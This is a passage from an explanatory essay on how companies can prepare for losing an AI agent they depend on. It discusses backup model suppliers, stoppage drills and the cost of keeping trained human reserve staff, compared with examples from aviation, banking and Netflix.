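If the agent software accepts several models, a company can change the model and keep the rest of the system. OpenClaw 2026.9.2 added support for models from both OpenAI and Meta, according to its *Release notes*. A second model protects against a price rise, a retired model or a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. A company that rents a complete agent, such as Microsoft's Autopilot, would need a second agent service and a way to move its records there.

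The purchasing company needs to use its backup regularly, or it will discover the faults only in an emergency. It could run one review in ten through both models and have a buyer compare the results. If the second contract cost $20,000 a year and the buyer's time cost $10,000, the total would be $30,000 a year. She should compare the timing as well as the answers. Marsden and colleagues abandoned a trial of another model because it changed how fast the characters acted by a factor of about six.

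A second supplier doesn't help when suppliers fail at the same time, as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI did on 3 September. It also doesn't correct a bad record, because the new model would read the same outdated instruction about D. Nor does it restore skills the buyer has lost. The Pentagon's exit is the best evidence that alternatives help, though that exit still took seven months.

### Rehearsing a stoppage

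A rehearsal shows whether these preparations work together. Eurasia Review suggests that a company buying a purchasing agent first ask the vendor to simulate an order whose confirmation gets lost. An employee checks the order by phone or another approved route, and the vendor then restores the agent's connection. The agent passes if the next shift can work out what happened and the company ends up with exactly one authorised purchase. The company also checks that it can stop the agent from spending money while still letting it read records and write drafts.

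Software companies have gone further and caused real failures for practice. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the machines it rented to customers. Netflix reported that the restarts affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers and that 22 didn't come back, but that its service had no downtime. This is encouraging, though it is Netflix's own account and other precautions may have helped. Spare servers are also easier to keep ready than spare buyers, because people lose skills they don't use.

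Banks' resolution plans show that an exit plan may go unused when it is needed. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required large banks to explain how they could fail without causing wider damage. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but arranged a takeover by UBS instead, so nobody learned whether the plan would have worked. The purchasing company could likewise have a sound exit plan that its directors are too nervous to use, so they should take part in the rehearsal and practise giving the order to stop.

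Aviation is the closest comparison, because pilots have to take over work that a machine normally does. The US aviation regulator's alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (FAA, 2017) says airlines should encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, at times for the whole departure and arrival. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that familiar, repeated exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill. Similarly, a purchasing drill that always began with the same missing order might not measure how well staff could take over purchasing.

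Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) agrees that constant use of automation doesn't maintain manual skills, but says airlines should carefully assess when pilots may practise on passenger flights. A drill can cause harm, so the purchasing company should begin its drills with low-value orders and keep the agent ready to resume.

Research on pilots also suggests which skills to practise. In a study led by Stephen Casner of NASA, pilots' control skills and instrument scanning held up well even with little practice, but mental skills, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, had weakened (Werfelman, *Use It or Lose It*, 2015). According to the study itself, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, mental skills need more frequent practice than hand-eye skills, however well people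 first learned them. However, *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots, concludes that automation erodes fine control. A buyer's equivalent of these mental skills is judging whether a supplier's excuse is plausible, which she won't practise by filling in order forms.

Many organisations will skip their drills, as airlines do with manual flying even though lives depend on that skill. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents said that pilots avoided manual flying because they feared that flight-data monitoring would flag their deviations, and that many airlines discouraged or prohibited it on normal flights. Less experienced pilots practised less. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that 62% of respondents to another survey, in Latin America and the Caribbean, said their airline's policy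 didn't allow manual flying without limitations.

The purchasing company could schedule its drills in quiet weeks, report any cancellation to the board, and keep drill mistakes out of staff appraisals. It could also let the agent's mandate lapse if the company missed two drills in a row, so that directors would have to hold the drill or openly waive the rule. These measures don't guarantee realistic drills. The aviation guidance is based partly on accidents and incidents in which weak manual skills played a part. Those cases are good evidence of the danger, but they don't establish how much practice is enough.

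### Four people in reserve

A drill is useful only if someone can do the work. Suppose the purchasing company has grown, and each day without parts now costs it $200,000. Four trained people would cost $320,000 a year and would shorten a long stoppage by eight days. The yearly chance of a stoppage at which they pay for themselves is:

break-even chance = yearly cost ÷ (days saved × loss per day)

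320,000 ÷ (8 × 200,000) = 0.20, or 20%

If the chance is 30%, the reserve saves an average of $480,000 a year and is worth having. If the chance is 10%, it saves an average of $160,000 a year, half of what it costs.

A stoppage counts only if it lasts long enough for the reserve to save eight days. The Microsoft outage in November lasted about a day, so it wouldn't count. Nobody has good figures for how often companies lose a persistent agent for weeks, but the directors can at least ask whether they expect that to happen more than once in five years.

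The break-even chance also depends on how the four people spend their time. If they do reviews and check the agent's work, and this is worth $160,000 a year, the reserve's net cost halves and the break-even chance falls to 10%. If they do nothing useful and get so little practice that they save only four days, the chance rises to 40%. Giving the reserve a share of the real work therefore makes sense, and it would also keep someone at the company able to judge the agent's decisions.

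For a hospital, the calculation leaves out the main loss, which is harm to patients. Suppose a hospital's agent sends urgent test results to doctors and follows up when nobody responds. A stoppage costs the hospital only $20,000 a day, but on average one patient is seriously harmed every two days because a doctor sees a result too late. The reserve costs the same as before and again shortens the stoppage by eight days.

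| | Purchasing company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved in one stoppage | $1,600,000 | $160,000 |
| Patients spared serious harm in one stoppage | None | 4 |
| Break-even chance, counting only money | 20% | None (it would take two stoppages a year) |
| Average yearly saving if the chance is 5% | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Patients spared per year, on average, if the chance is 5% | None | 0.2 |

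At a 5% chance, the company would do better without the reserve. The hospital would pay a net $312,000 a year to spare an average of 0.2 patients, or about $1.56 million for each patient. The hospital can't use the formula to decide whether that is too much. It could compare the figure with what it spends to prevent similar harm in other ways, or set a limit on how long an urgent result may wait and hire enough people to meet it.

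A time limit could require more than four people, because keeping one post staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. The hospital could instead train nurses and clerks already on duty to take over the most urgent results and let the rest wait.

### Competitors without a reserve

A rival that keeps no reserve saves $320,000 a year and can charge lower prices. If the chance of a long stoppage is really 10%, those savings will exceed its losses on average. The company might still want the reserve if a loss of $1.6 million could bankrupt it, which is also why people buy fire insurance. The reserve could also help it win customers during a stoppage, especially if its rivals depend on the same model and stop at the same time. But a long stoppage might not happen for ten years, and a manager who cuts the reserve might be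 promoted before then.

A shared requirement would reduce the rival's advantage. EU financial firms already have to test exit plans for critical functions that depend on outside digital services, and a large customer could write a similar condition into its contracts with parts makers. The condition should require parts makers to show that people can do the work, because a firm can write a plan without employing anyone who could carry it out.

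Four similar companies could also split the cost of one reserve. Each would spend $80,000 a year, and the break-even chance would fall to 5%. The reserve staff would have to know all four companies' suppliers, which the companies might not want if they compete with each other. The reserve could work well if one company lost its agent, but if a faulty model update stopped all four agents at once, each company would get only one person.
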